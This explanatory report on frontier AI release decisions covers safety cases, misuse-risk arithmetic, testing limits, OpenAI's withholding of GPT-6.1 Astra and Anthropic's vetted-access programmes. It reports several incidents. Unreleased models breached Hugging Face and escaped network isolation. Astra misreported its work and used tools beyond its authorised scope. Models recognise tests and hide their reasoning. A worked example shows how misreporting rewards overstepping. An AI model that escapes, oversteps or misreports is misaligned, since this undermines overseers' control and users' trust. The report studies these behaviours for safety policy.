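A threshold indicates when a developer needs stronger protection, and a safety case, a method taken from other safety-critical industries, is meant to show that the protection is enough. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Because the argument applies only to that context, a case for use by 50 vetted security firms does not support public release. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) also counts applying a model to real-world tasks as deployment, so a developer may need a case before its own staff start using a model.

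Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, shows what such an argument looks like in practice. Its section on misalignment divides the overall conclusion into claims that a reader can challenge separately. Among them are that models probably lack strong hidden abilities, that the expected harm from known misalignment is low, and that Anthropic has considered the right threats. Another claim is that severe misalignment affecting all of a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have gone undetected. Anthropic supports it with four lines of evidence:

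- its experience with earlier models
- experiments in which it designed training to produce misalignment
- the particular training used for these models
- the alignment assessment.

Alone, each line of evidence supports only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Anthropic gets to "very unlikely" by combining them, which is reasonable if they would not all fail for the same reason. Suppose two checks would each miss a misaligned model 20% of the time. Both would miss it 4% of the time if their failures are independent, but 20% of the time if one trick defeats both. A model's ability to recognise tests could cause this kind of shared failure, since it might affect both the assessment and the good record of earlier models. Anthropic lists this possibility as a limitation of its argument.

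OpenAI took up safety cases later, in September 2026, when its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documents before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. In reinforcement learning, developers reward a model for good results as it works through tasks. The company described full safety cases as an aspiration because each new level of ability brings behaviour that is hard to predict, which makes it difficult to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

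Two months later OpenAI engaged four outside organisations to assess its models and safeguards. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* lists the claims that one of them, Apollo Research, will examine: that training did not encourage models to subvert oversight, that strong tests do not bring out such behaviour, that models have not attempted it in internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. The claims depend on each other, since finding no attempts in internal use means little if the monitors would have missed them.

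### Estimating harm from misuse

A safety case may establish that a model is dangerous in some hands and still leave open whether to release it generally or to a closed class. For harm by malicious users, a simple formula helps to compare the two:

Expected serious incidents = users × malicious share × share of attempts that pass the safeguards × chance of serious harm per attempt that passes

The formula assumes one attempt per malicious user. The numbers below are invented and cover one year. The closed class has no blocking because its members need the dangerous abilities for their work.

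| Input | General release | Closed class |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 10,000,000 | 10,000 |
| Malicious share | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Attempts that pass the safeguards | 5% | 100% |
| Chance of serious harm per attempt that passes | 1% | 1% |
| Expected serious incidents | 0.05 | 0.0001 |

General release brings in 100 malicious users. Five get past the safeguards, and each of those has a 1% chance of causing serious harm, which gives 0.05 expected incidents a year, or one every 20 years. For the closed class, there is also a 1% chance that a malicious outsider obtains a stolen account, which adds 0.0001 expected incidents and brings the total to 0.0002. On these numbers, general release is 250 times as dangerous.

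That advantage depends heavily on account security. Without blocking, each account controlled by a hostile user carries a 1% chance of serious harm. If five of the 10,000 accounts were stolen, the closed class would be as dangerous as general release.

The comparison so far ignores what the public loses when a developer closes access. Suppose general release would bring $1 billion more in benefits over the year than closed access. Closing access prevents 0.0498 expected incidents, so it is worth losing those benefits only if a serious incident would do more than about $20 billion of damage. If an incident does $1 billion of damage, the threshold in OpenAI's Governance Framework, closing access prevents about $50 million in expected damage, and general release is clearly better. If it does $200 billion, which fits the Preparedness Framework's definition, closing access prevents about $10 billion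 and is clearly better. The definition of severe harm can therefore determine the choice of action before anyone has tested a model.

Better safeguards can also reverse the ranking. If an incident would cost $100 billion and 5% of attempts get through, closing access is much better than general release. If the developer reduced that rate to 1%, the expected damage prevented by closing access would fall to $980 million, slightly less than the $1 billion of lost benefits, so general release would rank slightly higher. A jailbreak that worked every time would strengthen the case for closing access by raising the expected number of incidents under general release from 0.05 to 1.

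The inputs are uncertain. Ziosi and colleagues report that methods for anticipating misuse are still immature and that most organisations do not list misuse scenarios systematically. If the estimates of the malicious share and the chance of serious harm are each wrong by a factor of ten, the answer could change a hundredfold. The formula also treats a dollar of benefit and a dollar of damage alike, even when they fall on different people. Its main use is to show which assumptions the decision depends on, so that developers can measure them and critics can dispute them.

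### When the model is the hazard

The formula starts from malicious users, so it fails when the danger is the model's own conduct. If a developer refuses release, the model has no outside users and the formula gives an expected harm of zero, even though the developer's staff may be using the model every day.

Suppose, again with invented figures, that staff give a model a million tasks a year and it does something dangerous in 1 in 100,000 of them. Monitoring misses 10% of those cases, and 1% of the missed cases do serious harm. The expected number of serious incidents is then 0.01 a year, 50 times the estimate for the closed class, before anyone outside the company has used the model. Even this calculation is too simple for a model with hidden goals, which might misbehave mainly when monitoring is weak. Many copies of the model could also fail together because they share the same weights.

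Events at OpenAI in 2026 confirm that an unreleased model can cause harm outside the company. In July, one of its unreleased models breached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. On 20 September, a model in training used a misconfiguration of DNS, the internet's address system, to get past its network isolation and reach part of the internet. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report on the company's November account. The same report explains that risk rises again when staff begin to use a model, because they may let it reach more of the internet and more of the company's messages, code and internal systems.

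In its August report, Anthropic likewise judges that catastrophic harm from some kinds of misalignment is more likely to come from use inside the company than from outside use. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal deployment of any model that reaches the High level in cybersecurity.

The source of the danger narrows the choice of action. If the danger comes from malicious users, a developer can reduce it by choosing who gets access, and closing access may be enough. The developer should refuse release if it cannot find a group that would use the model safely, or cannot secure that group's accounts. If the danger comes from the model itself, vetting users helps only as far as those users supervise it better, and refusing release still leaves the developer's staff using it. Quarantine fits this danger better because it restricts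 what the model can reach as well as who can use it. Government denial brings in a public authority, which may reject the developer's estimate or give more weight to damage that the developer would not have to pay for.

### What a clean test can establish

The number of test trials limits how confident a developer can be that a model's dangerous failures are rare enough. If a model fails at a rate *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a failure rate of 0.1% and 3,000 trials, this is about 5%. Testers who see no failures in 3,000 trials can therefore conclude, with 95% confidence, only that the rate is below about 0.1%.

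At that rate, a million runs would produce 1,000 failures. The true rate might be much lower, or zero, but the test cannot establish that. As a rule of thumb, the upper limit on the failure rate after a clean test is three divided by the number of trials. To show with the same confidence that a failure happens less than once in a million runs, testers would need about three million clean trials.

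The same arithmetic helps explain why Anthropic's early review of Mythos Preview missed behaviour that later appeared in use. A test of 1,150 trials, about the number of scenarios in the company's main audit, has only an 11% chance of catching a behaviour that occurs once in 10,000 runs. Auditors can improve the odds by designing scenarios that provoke bad behaviour, but they then learn more about whether the behaviour is possible and less about how often it would happen in ordinary work.

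Real tests usually provide weaker evidence than the calculation assumes. A model that handles one version of a request correctly will probably handle the others too, so 3,000 versions do not count as 3,000 independent trials. The trials also need to resemble real use, and a clean result from short tests is weak evidence of how a model will behave in long working sessions. A low average failure rate can also hide a serious weakness, because attackers search for the few requests that work.

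Because tests can miss failures, developers combine test results with protections that would limit the damage. OpenAI uses several layers of protection so that it does not depend on any one of them. A developer can also accept a less certain test result if it gives the model fewer users or fewer permissions. At the same failure rate, fewer users means fewer failures, and fewer permissions means less damage from each. This is a practical reason to open access in stages.

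### The value of waiting

When evidence is weak, a developer also has to choose between deciding now and waiting for more. Waiting is useful because the developer can release a model later but cannot undo a serious incident. However, the public goes without the model's benefits in the meantime. In its November account, OpenAI accepts that its new safety requirements slow releases and argues that they give it more confidence to move forward.

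To compare the two in the misuse example, suppose an incident would cost $100 billion and general release would bring $1 billion a year in extra benefits. The developer does not know whether its safeguards are strong and let through 0.5% of attempts, or weak and let through 5%. Compared with keeping access closed for the year, general release gains $520 million if the safeguards are strong and loses $3.98 billion if they are weak. Three months of further testing would show which is true. A developer that waits for the result would release the model for the remaining nine months only if the safeguards prove strong.

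| Probability that the safeguards are strong | Expected value of releasing now | Expected value of waiting three months |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | −$1,730 million | $195 million |
| 90% | $70 million | $351 million |
| 99% | $475 million | $386 million |

In the middle row, the developer is 90% sure that its safeguards are strong. If it compared only immediate release with keeping the model closed all year, it would release the model. But waiting is worth five times as much as immediate release, because it avoids most of the possible loss and gives up only a quarter of the possible gain. With these invented numbers, immediate release becomes better than waiting once the developer is about 97% sure.

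The example assumes that the tests will be conclusive. If they could not distinguish strong safeguards from weak ones, the developer would lose three months of benefits and learn nothing. A developer that delays a release should therefore state what evidence it is waiting for and what result would change its decision. Sometimes only monitored use will produce that evidence, as it did for Mythos Preview.

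## Refusing release: when a developer keeps a finished model back

A developer that waits for more evidence still expects to release the model. If the evidence is unfavorable, the developer may decide not to release it at all, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra on 28 September 2026. The company had planned to offer the model in ChatGPT and Codex, its programming tool.

### What a refusal covers and leaves open

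Refusing release means giving outsiders no way to run the model, whether through a product, an API or downloaded weights. The developer still has the model and must decide separately what to do with it.

A developer's staff may keep using a model that the company has refused to release. OpenAI, for example, reviews internal use and outside release separately. A developer can also shut the model down entirely. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI deactivated an unnamed, unreleased model that had played a key role in the July attack on Hugging Face.

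The developer can publish or sell the model's work without letting anyone else use the model. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported that an Anthropic mathematician had used an unreleased research version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem more than 150 years old.

The developer can also build its next model from the base model of the one it refused to release. Developers usually produce a base model by pre-training on a huge body of text, then shape its behaviour with further training, including reinforcement learning. According to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, OpenAI will keep using the base model behind GPT-6.1 Astra for later versions of GPT-6. It plans to find the cause of the bad behaviour and use reinforcement learning to reward the right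 behaviour.

A developer can hold back one model and still go ahead with related ones. A day after the refusal, *OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol delivers Astra-like performance at a dramatically lower price* (Wheatley, 2026) covered another model in the 6.1 series. The refusal probably hurt OpenAI less than dropping the whole series would have.

A developer that refuses to release a model does not have to publish its test results. Developers usually publish a system card at launch, so a withheld model may not get one. Anthropic published a long one for Mythos Preview anyway. Experts had much less information about GPT-6.1 Astra when they commented in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*. Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford welcomed the decision but observed that OpenAI had not publicly defined the standards the model failed to meet. Andrea Baronchelli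 of City St George's, University of London, compared the model to a car whose brakes sometimes fail, which no carmaker should sell, but acknowledged that the published information did not show how likely the model was to cause harm.

### What OpenAI found in GPT-6.1 Astra

Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained the decision to scrap the model's release in a public statement and in an interview with the *Wall Street Journal*, which broke the story. Zeff (2026) reports in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* that the model wrote better than its predecessors and was better at completing difficult tasks from start to finish without help. But it was less honest about its work than its predecessor and worse at what OpenAI calls "scope authorization". It pushed ahead without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools and services even when that might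 be unsafe.

Jain described a trade-off between keeping a model within its authorised scope and avoiding "laziness", or giving up when a task becomes difficult. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* reported that GPT-6.1 Astra was less lazy than earlier models but "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within scope or on how it described its work.

An example with invented numbers shows how training can produce this trade-off. In it, a model meets an obstacle, such as a file it has no permission to open. The model earns 1 point for finishing the task and nothing for stopping to ask. Bypassing the obstacle without permission finishes the task 80% of the time, but the developer deducts 2 points whenever it detects the bypass.

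- If the developer detects half of these cases, overstepping earns an average of 0.8 − (2 × 0.5) = −0.2 points, and training discourages it.
- If the model misreports what it did and detection falls to 20%, overstepping earns 0.8 − (2 × 0.2) = 0.4 points, and training encourages it.

Dishonesty and overstepping can therefore reinforce each other. The developer could give 0.5 points for stopping to ask, which is more than overstepping now earns. But if the model also has a permitted way forward that is difficult and works only 40% of the time, trying it earns 0.4 points on average. The model would learn to stop and ask there too, and users would find it lazy. Better detection avoids this problem because it makes overstepping less rewarding without penalising honest effort. OpenAI had not yet established what went wrong with GPT-6.1 Astra, so the example shows only one possible cause.

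The predecessor had set a high standard, at least on OpenAI's own tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, published when that model launched on 3 September, called it the company's most aligned model. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI had built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorised target. GPT-6 Astra never did, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, did so 48% of the time when tested without the safeguards used in its public version.

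In simulations by the British government's AISI, however, GPT-6 Astra was more likely than two earlier OpenAI models to carry out unauthorised supply-chain attacks, which reach a target through software it relies on, Mint reported. Both results can be right because the two tests measured different things, but a perfect score on a test of staying in scope does not establish that a model will stay in scope elsewhere. Finding that a model is worse than its predecessor gives the developer a useful warning, but it is a poor measure of danger when the predecessor's own results vary this much.

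Companies have less to gain from publicising this kind of refusal than from announcing that a model is too powerful to sell, because few customers want an assistant that misleads them about its work. But OpenAI had other reasons to appear cautious that week. It had just paused training of its most advanced models, and AI executives were due to meet President Trump the next day (Associated Press, 2026).

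### Poor alignment and dangerous ability need different remedies

In August, OpenAI delayed GPT-6 Astra because of the model's skill at cyberattack. It released the model in September, even though the model had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says the company had significantly strengthened its protections against harmful cyber actions. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that OpenAI also limited the most advanced cyber features to a small group of testers. OpenAI treated the model's ability as something it could manage by controlling who used it and for what.

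That remedy would have done little for GPT-6.1 Astra. The model could give a vetted security engineer a false account of its work as easily as it could anyone else. Expert users might catch more of its mistakes, but the model was meant partly to work with less human help. If it had also kept its predecessor's skill at cyberattack, a habit of overstepping would have been even more dangerous.

The two problems also call for different evidence before release. When a model is aligned but too capable, the developer needs better safeguards, or defenders need time to repair their systems, as with Mythos Preview. When alignment falls short, the developer has to change the model's behaviour and then show that the change is real. Barez warned that training a model to do better on the tests that exposed a problem may not fix the cause. He wanted evidence that the improvement holds beyond those tests.

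OpenAI acknowledged much of this difficulty on 3 December, when it published an account of how it measures alignment. RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI виявила сліпу зону безпеки ШІ* (2026) reports that fixed tests let the company compare generations of models and notice when one gets worse, as happened with GPT-6.1 Astra. But the tests cover only known problems, and models can learn to recognise the tests. OpenAI therefore also monitors models in real use and has AI agents search for bad behaviour.

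Tests can also make a model look worse than it is. In one of OpenAI's studies, models that were more prone to reason about how testers would judge them heeded warnings more often in real work than in similar tests. A developer that refuses release on test results alone could therefore withhold a model that would have behaved acceptably. That mistake is usually less harmful than releasing a dangerous model, particularly when users already have a good predecessor, but the possibility of making it is a reason to check a refused model again.

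### Delay, refusal and a standing policy

The press disagreed over whether OpenAI had delayed or cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra. In most such disputes, a release is delayed if the developer still intends to release the same finished model, and cancelled otherwise.

| | Delay | Refusal of one model | Standing policy of no release |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the developer decides | To release this model later | Not to release this model, though a successor may follow | Not to release any model above a stated level |
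| Example | GPT-6 Astra, August 2026 | GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | None adopted by Anthropic or OpenAI as of late November 2026 |
| What would lead to release | Finished tests or stronger safeguards | A retrained successor that passes | A change of policy |
| Main weakness | The planned date puts pressure on the tests | The successor may have the same fault | Nobody outside gets the benefits, and the developer keeps the model |

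GPT-6 Astra was a plain case of delay. When OpenAI slowed its work on the model, it said it would eventually release it, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). The company released the model 27 days after announcing the slowdown. With GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI turned its attention to the safety of future models, which it expected to be even more capable. This fits a refusal better than a delay, though customers may eventually get a successor built on the same base.

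An indefinite delay can end quickly or become a refusal without any announcement. In July 2025 OpenAI postponed its first open-weight model in years to run more safety tests, and gave no new date. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that "once weights are out, they can’t be pulled back", as quoted in The Hans India's *Sam Altman Confirms Indefinite Delay of OpenAI’s Open-Source Model Over Safety*. The company had not said what test results would lead it to release or withhold the model, so outsiders could not have known whether the delay would last weeks or become permanent. OpenAI published the weights in August.

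### The debate over permanent non-release

In November 2026 the debate expanded from individual models to all of the most powerful ones. On 24 November, Mills reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies' most powerful internal models could be released safely. More than two dozen unnamed people familiar with the discussions described arguments over whether to stop releasing frontier models to the public and keep them for internal use, and whether to train new ones at all. Some thought the safety problems were fixable and others did not.

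Spokespeople for both companies were more cautious on the record. OpenAI's pointed to new safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic's said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company. Neither company announced a policy of withholding models permanently, and unwire.hk cautioned in *Anthropic、OpenAI 開發中模型 實力太強難以控制 員工憂無法安全推出* (2026) that the discussions were not a formal decision by either one.

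The claims in the report have very different amounts of public support.

| Claim by Mills's unnamed sources | What the companies have disclosed | What the public evidence supports |
|---|---|---|
| Unreleased models are far more powerful than released ones | Mathematical work by unreleased models | Great strength in mathematics, but not an equal lead in every field |
| The models are difficult or impossible to control in internal tests | OpenAI models escaped isolation in July and September | Difficult, but not impossible |
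| The most advanced models hide their reasoning or invent a cover story | An early Mythos Preview often acted against its written reasoning in one artificial test | Misleading reasoning can occur, but its frequency in newer models is unknown |
| Many employees think release would be unsafe | Neither company's reply gave a figure | Serious worry among some staff, but not how many share it |

The account draws on more than two dozen sources with direct knowledge, so it is unlikely to be invented. But people who speak to a reporter about their employer may be more worried than their colleagues. The account is good evidence that the debate took place, but weaker evidence about the models, because readers cannot check the tests behind it.

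One researcher told Mills that models smarter than people would be able to trick them, and that many current safety methods would then stop working. Mills says the internal models had not yet surpassed human intellect in virtually every field, so this forecast about future models does not by itself mean that today's models must be withheld permanently.

### The case for keeping the strongest models inside

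Supporters of a standing policy can argue that it does not require developers to tell dangerous models from safe ones, while case-by-case decisions depend on tests that are becoming less reliable. If a dangerous model can get the same test results as a safe one, a developer that releases every model that passes will eventually release a dangerous one.

A rule set well in advance would also protect the decision from commercial pressure, provided managers keep to it. Employees told Mills that they feared executives would choose profits over safety. When a launch date is close and a rival has just released something better, managers have a strong reason to accept a doubtful test result, and an existing rule gives them less to argue about.

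A developer might refuse to release a model's full abilities but still let the public use some of them. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* described a proposal to offer limited access through business, scientific and mathematical applications. A chemist could, for example, use a tool that proposed battery materials but could not use the same model for a cyberattack. How well this protected the public would depend on whether users could make the application do things it was not built for.

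The case for refusing release is strongest for weights, because a developer cannot recall them once they are published. A developer could permanently refuse to publish the weights of the most dangerous models and still allow some supervised access.

### The case against

A model kept inside the company can still escape, deceive its supervisors or damage systems. On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published an OpenAI essay, *People must remain in control of the future*, which inadvertently shows why a ban on release might miss the main danger. According to the summary in InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), they argued that even a fully aligned system could slip out of human control if its abilities went far beyond what people can understand. If so, the danger begins when the company builds the system, whether or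 not it ever sells it.

A standing policy of withholding the best models would also give the developer a large advantage. Its staff could use the strongest model to do research, write software and train the next model, while everyone else worked with weaker tools. With no comparable competitor, the company could charge more for the results. Outsiders would find it hard to judge how far ahead it was. In their essay, Altman and Brockman say that commercial competition gives people choice and helps prevent concentrated power. Keeping the best models inside a few companies would weaken both effects.

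Using an unreleased model internally could also weaken the motive to solve the safety problem. OpenAI has to improve the behaviour that held back GPT-6.1 Astra if it wants to earn money from a successor in ChatGPT. It would have less reason to do so if it could profit from an internal model that didn't meet the standard for release. The danger of an accident would still give it some reason, but the company might tolerate faults in a tool for its own engineers that it would never accept in a product.

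Supporters could point to outside inspection, which is valuable, but a handful of inspectors cannot replace the variety of work that the public would give a model, and they would not share in its benefits. OpenAI has already given assessors access to some unreleased models. According to thezvi, Apollo Research will place six people at OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. thezvi considered this arrangement weaker than Altman's earlier promise of access equal to an employee's.

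The objections are much less serious for a temporary policy with a stated exit condition. On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a similar policy for development rather than release. Developers would agree on a limit and commit not to build more capable models until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to pass a defined milestone.

Pachocki would base the limit partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. To calculate it, researchers average the natural logarithms of the probabilities the model gave to each correct next token (a word or piece of a word), reverse the sign and raise *e* to the result. Better models have lower perplexity. For example, if the probability a model gives to every correct token rises from 1/8 to 1/4, its perplexity falls from 8 to 4.

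Mint's *What is perplexity metric* reported that Pachocki acknowledged several problems with the measure. Laboratories use different data, so their perplexity scores are hard to compare. Letting a model reason step by step before answering makes it much more capable without lowering its perplexity. Perplexity is also a poor measure of conduct. OpenAI intends to build later models on GPT-6.1 Astra's base, so a limit set by the base model's perplexity would treat the refused model and a well-behaved successor alike. Pachocki proposed using other measurements too, but developers would still need to decide on each release separately.

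Altman and Brockman took up the idea in their essay, proposing shared limits that could change as safety methods improved. Each company would show that it had adequate safeguards before a model crossed a limit. This would let development continue under conditions, which is very different from permanently withholding the strongest models. InfoCom noted that the essay left open how anyone would enforce the limits and what part governments might play.

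## Closed access: opening a model to vetted users only

Closed access lets defenders repair software using a model that the developer would not give to unknown customers. How well it prevents misuse depends on how well the developer can distinguish trustworthy users from others.

Some developers restrict a whole model to vetted users. Others let everyone use the model but give only vetted users its full help with tasks such as writing exploits. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview to vetted users in April 2026, then released a successor in June with only some capabilities restricted.

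### Closing a whole model: Project Glasswing

Anthropic shared Mythos Preview through a programme called Project Glasswing, which began on 7 April with 11 outside partners. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists them as Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It expected members to look for flaws in their own systems and run penetration tests (authorised mock attacks). The company offered up to $100 million in credits to pay for the work. After that, it planned to charge $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens.

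On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, many in industries the first group had barely covered, such as power, water and healthcare. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) relayed a *Financial Times* report that NATO and ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, had also received access.

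Anthropic chose the new members of Project Glasswing mainly by how much damage an attack on their code could do. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimated that, for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. New members also had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before they could start. Choosing members this way favours organisations whose software many others depend on. This is efficient because one repair at a large vendor can protect thousands of customers who never use the model, but it does much less for an organisation that runs its own unusual software.

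Anthropic reported that by the time of the expansion, the initial partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, many of which still needed repair. The company acknowledged that checking, reporting and patching flaws had become the bottleneck. According to CyberScoop, users of Claude Security, a scanning product that then ran on the publicly available Opus 4.8, had also patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. The case for closed access therefore depends on the flaws that only the stronger model could find.

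Outsiders could check a few of Anthropic's reported findings. Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview had found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The flaw let an attacker crash any machine running OpenBSD just by connecting to it. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) found what appeared to be the fix in OpenBSD's public records. It was dated 25 March, and the surrounding code was about 27 years old. Willison thought Anthropic's caution was justified and accepted his exclusion as a reasonable trade-off.

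Mozilla's experience suggests that the work made software safer but may have to continue indefinitely. Brian Grinstead, a Mozilla engineer quoted in Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), said that each round of work with Claude models during the year had left fewer and subtler bugs in Firefox. But Mythos 5.2, the November version, roughly doubled its predecessor's discovery figures. If each new model finds flaws that the last one missed, defenders need early access to every generation.

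Access also has great commercial value. JPMorganChase was the only bank among the launch partners, and several of the other partners sell security products in competition with firms that had no access. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access. Anthropic had suggested in April that an independent body might eventually be the best home for such projects, but the company still decided who joined.

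### Closing only some capabilities: Fable and Mythos

On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to its Glasswing partners. The two share an underlying model but have different safeguards. A week earlier, Anthropic had written that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had safeguards strong enough for a general release of this kind.

In Fable, classifiers look for risky requests in cybersecurity and biology. When they flag one, the user gets an answer from a weaker model instead of a refusal. Anthropic set the first classifiers to be cautious and said they would sometimes flag harmless requests, but reported that they flagged requests in fewer than 5% of sessions on average.

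This arrangement leaves the dangerous ability in the public model. Anthropic attributes Mythos Preview's skill at cyberattack to its general strength in coding and reasoning, which is also what customers pay for. Only the classifiers keep ordinary Fable users from reaching that ability, so one reliable jailbreak could open it to everyone. Closing a whole model avoids that danger but also withholds the model's harmless uses.

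Anthropic has narrowed what Fable withholds with each version:

| Version and date | What Fable passes to a weaker model | Who can use Mythos |
|---|---|---|
| 5, 9 June 2026 | Some high-risk cyber and biology requests, with a wide margin for error | Glasswing partners |
| 5.1, 1 September 2026 | Penetration testing, writing exploits, scanning compiled programs for flaws, and biology research | A set of US organisations at first, then members of an expanded cyber programme from October |
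| 5.2, 9 November 2026 | High-risk cyber tasks such as penetration testing and writing exploits, and most biology research | Vetted users in cybersecurity and the life sciences |

Starting with version 5.1, anyone could use Fable to find software flaws, but not to write code that exploits them. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports that the cyber safeguards activated about 60% less often per session of Claude Code, the company's programming tool. In early tests of version 5.2, cyber blocks fell by about another 60% and biology blocks by about 40%. If the two cyber measurements are comparable, Fable 5.2 blocks about 16% as many cyber requests as Fable 5 did (0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16).

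Fewer blocks could mean that the classifiers make fewer mistakes or that they let more attacks through. Anthropic says the newest safeguards are as robust as those in version 5.1. Neither the outside testers it commissioned for version 5.1 nor its own staff found a jailbreak of critical severity, which is reassuring about the attacks they tried.

Ordinary users lose fairly little performance to the safeguards outside the restricted fields. On a test of scientific computing, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. The gap was wider for version 5.1 on a programming test, where Fable scored 55.8% and Mythos 60.9%. Biologists lose far more, since Anthropic still limited researchers in biology and chemistry to its weaker Opus models in August. It did so because work on a new drug can resemble work on a weapon.

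Anthropic built a separate route for researchers, the Life Sciences Verification Program, with the US government. Vetted researchers use Mythos with safeguards designed for professional research, while protections in other areas stay in place. The programme was still invitation-only in September, according to IntuitionLabs (2026), but organisations could apply by the time version 5.2 launched (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

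Anthropic also shares Mythos's output without letting users talk to the model. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that a model is most dangerous when a user can steer it directly. Since August, Claude Security has run Mythos in the background. A business customer points the product at its own code and receives a list of flaws with suggested patches, which a person must approve. The customer cannot ask Mythos to turn a flaw into an attack.

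This reaches many more defenders than vetting could, but a list of flaws is still somewhat useful to an attacker. A customer could scan open-source code that thousands of other organisations run, then write the exploits by hand or with another model. The extra risk has probably shrunk since September, when anyone became able to use Fable to find flaws.

### From application to withdrawal

The Cyber Verification Program is the main way into the closed class for security work. Until October 2026 it covered only Anthropic's Opus and Sonnet models, with a single level of access. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* now sets out three levels, each of which includes Mythos:

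| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work it covers | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, confirming that flaws are real | Authorised penetration tests, writing exploits and attack tools | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids and flight software |
| Who may apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
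| Number of users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target time for a decision | Two days | Two weeks | None |

The lowest access level makes many more users eligible than in April. An independent researcher with a paid Claude account can now apply to use a model that Anthropic once limited to about 50 organisations, though not for its full range of uses.

Under an October version of its *Cyber Verification Program*, Anthropic may reject an organisation if its main business has little to do with defence, if Anthropic cannot confirm its identity, or if someone might divert the model's abilities or force the organisation to hand over access. Anthropic is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. These criteria leave a lot to judgement, so an applicant cannot be sure in advance that it qualifies.

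An administrator must submit a single application for the organisation through an online portal. Organisations supply their legal name, address and registration number. Individuals need a physical passport or other government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie.

These checks establish who someone is, but the developer also needs to know what the person will do with the model. Every applicant describes its security work, and Red Team applicants must support the description with evidence. A small testing firm, for example, needs all of the following:

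- a business registration at least a year old
- public information about its testing services
- at least two testers with recognised qualifications
- a redacted contract or test report, or a client reference, from the past 12 months.

Anthropic prefers evidence it can check against an independent source, and a LinkedIn profile is usually not enough. An impostor could make a convincing website in an afternoon but would struggle to produce two qualified testers and a year of history, though a patient criminal group or an intelligence agency could still produce both. For Specialized Access, Anthropic reviews every organisation in depth with the US government.

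Members then accept contractual terms. Anthropic bans some activities at every level, including extortion, election interference and the mass destruction of data. By default, members may use the programme only for security work on their own systems. To serve customers, they need separate approval for each service or product, and a company officer has to sign off on it. Anthropic will approve a service in which the member's staff operate the model and give the customer a finished report. It does not yet accept applications for products that let customers prompt the model.

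On most business accounts, an administrator still has to assign the access to a particular team's workspace or role after approval, so a company can give it only to its security group, for example. The two higher levels have a user limit, and every administrator counts towards it. If an organisation using Anthropic's own developer platform exceeds its limit, all its workspaces lose this access until it is back within the limit.

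Security rules are stricter at higher levels. Red Team members need phishing-resistant logins, devices under the organisation's control, limits on outgoing network traffic and background checks on staff. They must also turn off API keys, which programs use as passwords and anyone can copy. Anthropic's software can enforce the rule on keys, but the organisation attests to its controls when it applies, and background checks are hard to verify from outside.

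Since 9 June, Anthropic has kept prompts to Mythos-class models and their outputs for 30 days to monitor how the models are used. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models* extends this to Fable's business customers, including those who had arranged for the company to keep nothing. The records allow Anthropic to notice an attacker who splits a project into requests that each look harmless. According to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security*, the company promises not to train models on the data, logs every time an employee looks at it and deletes it after 30 days in almost all cases.

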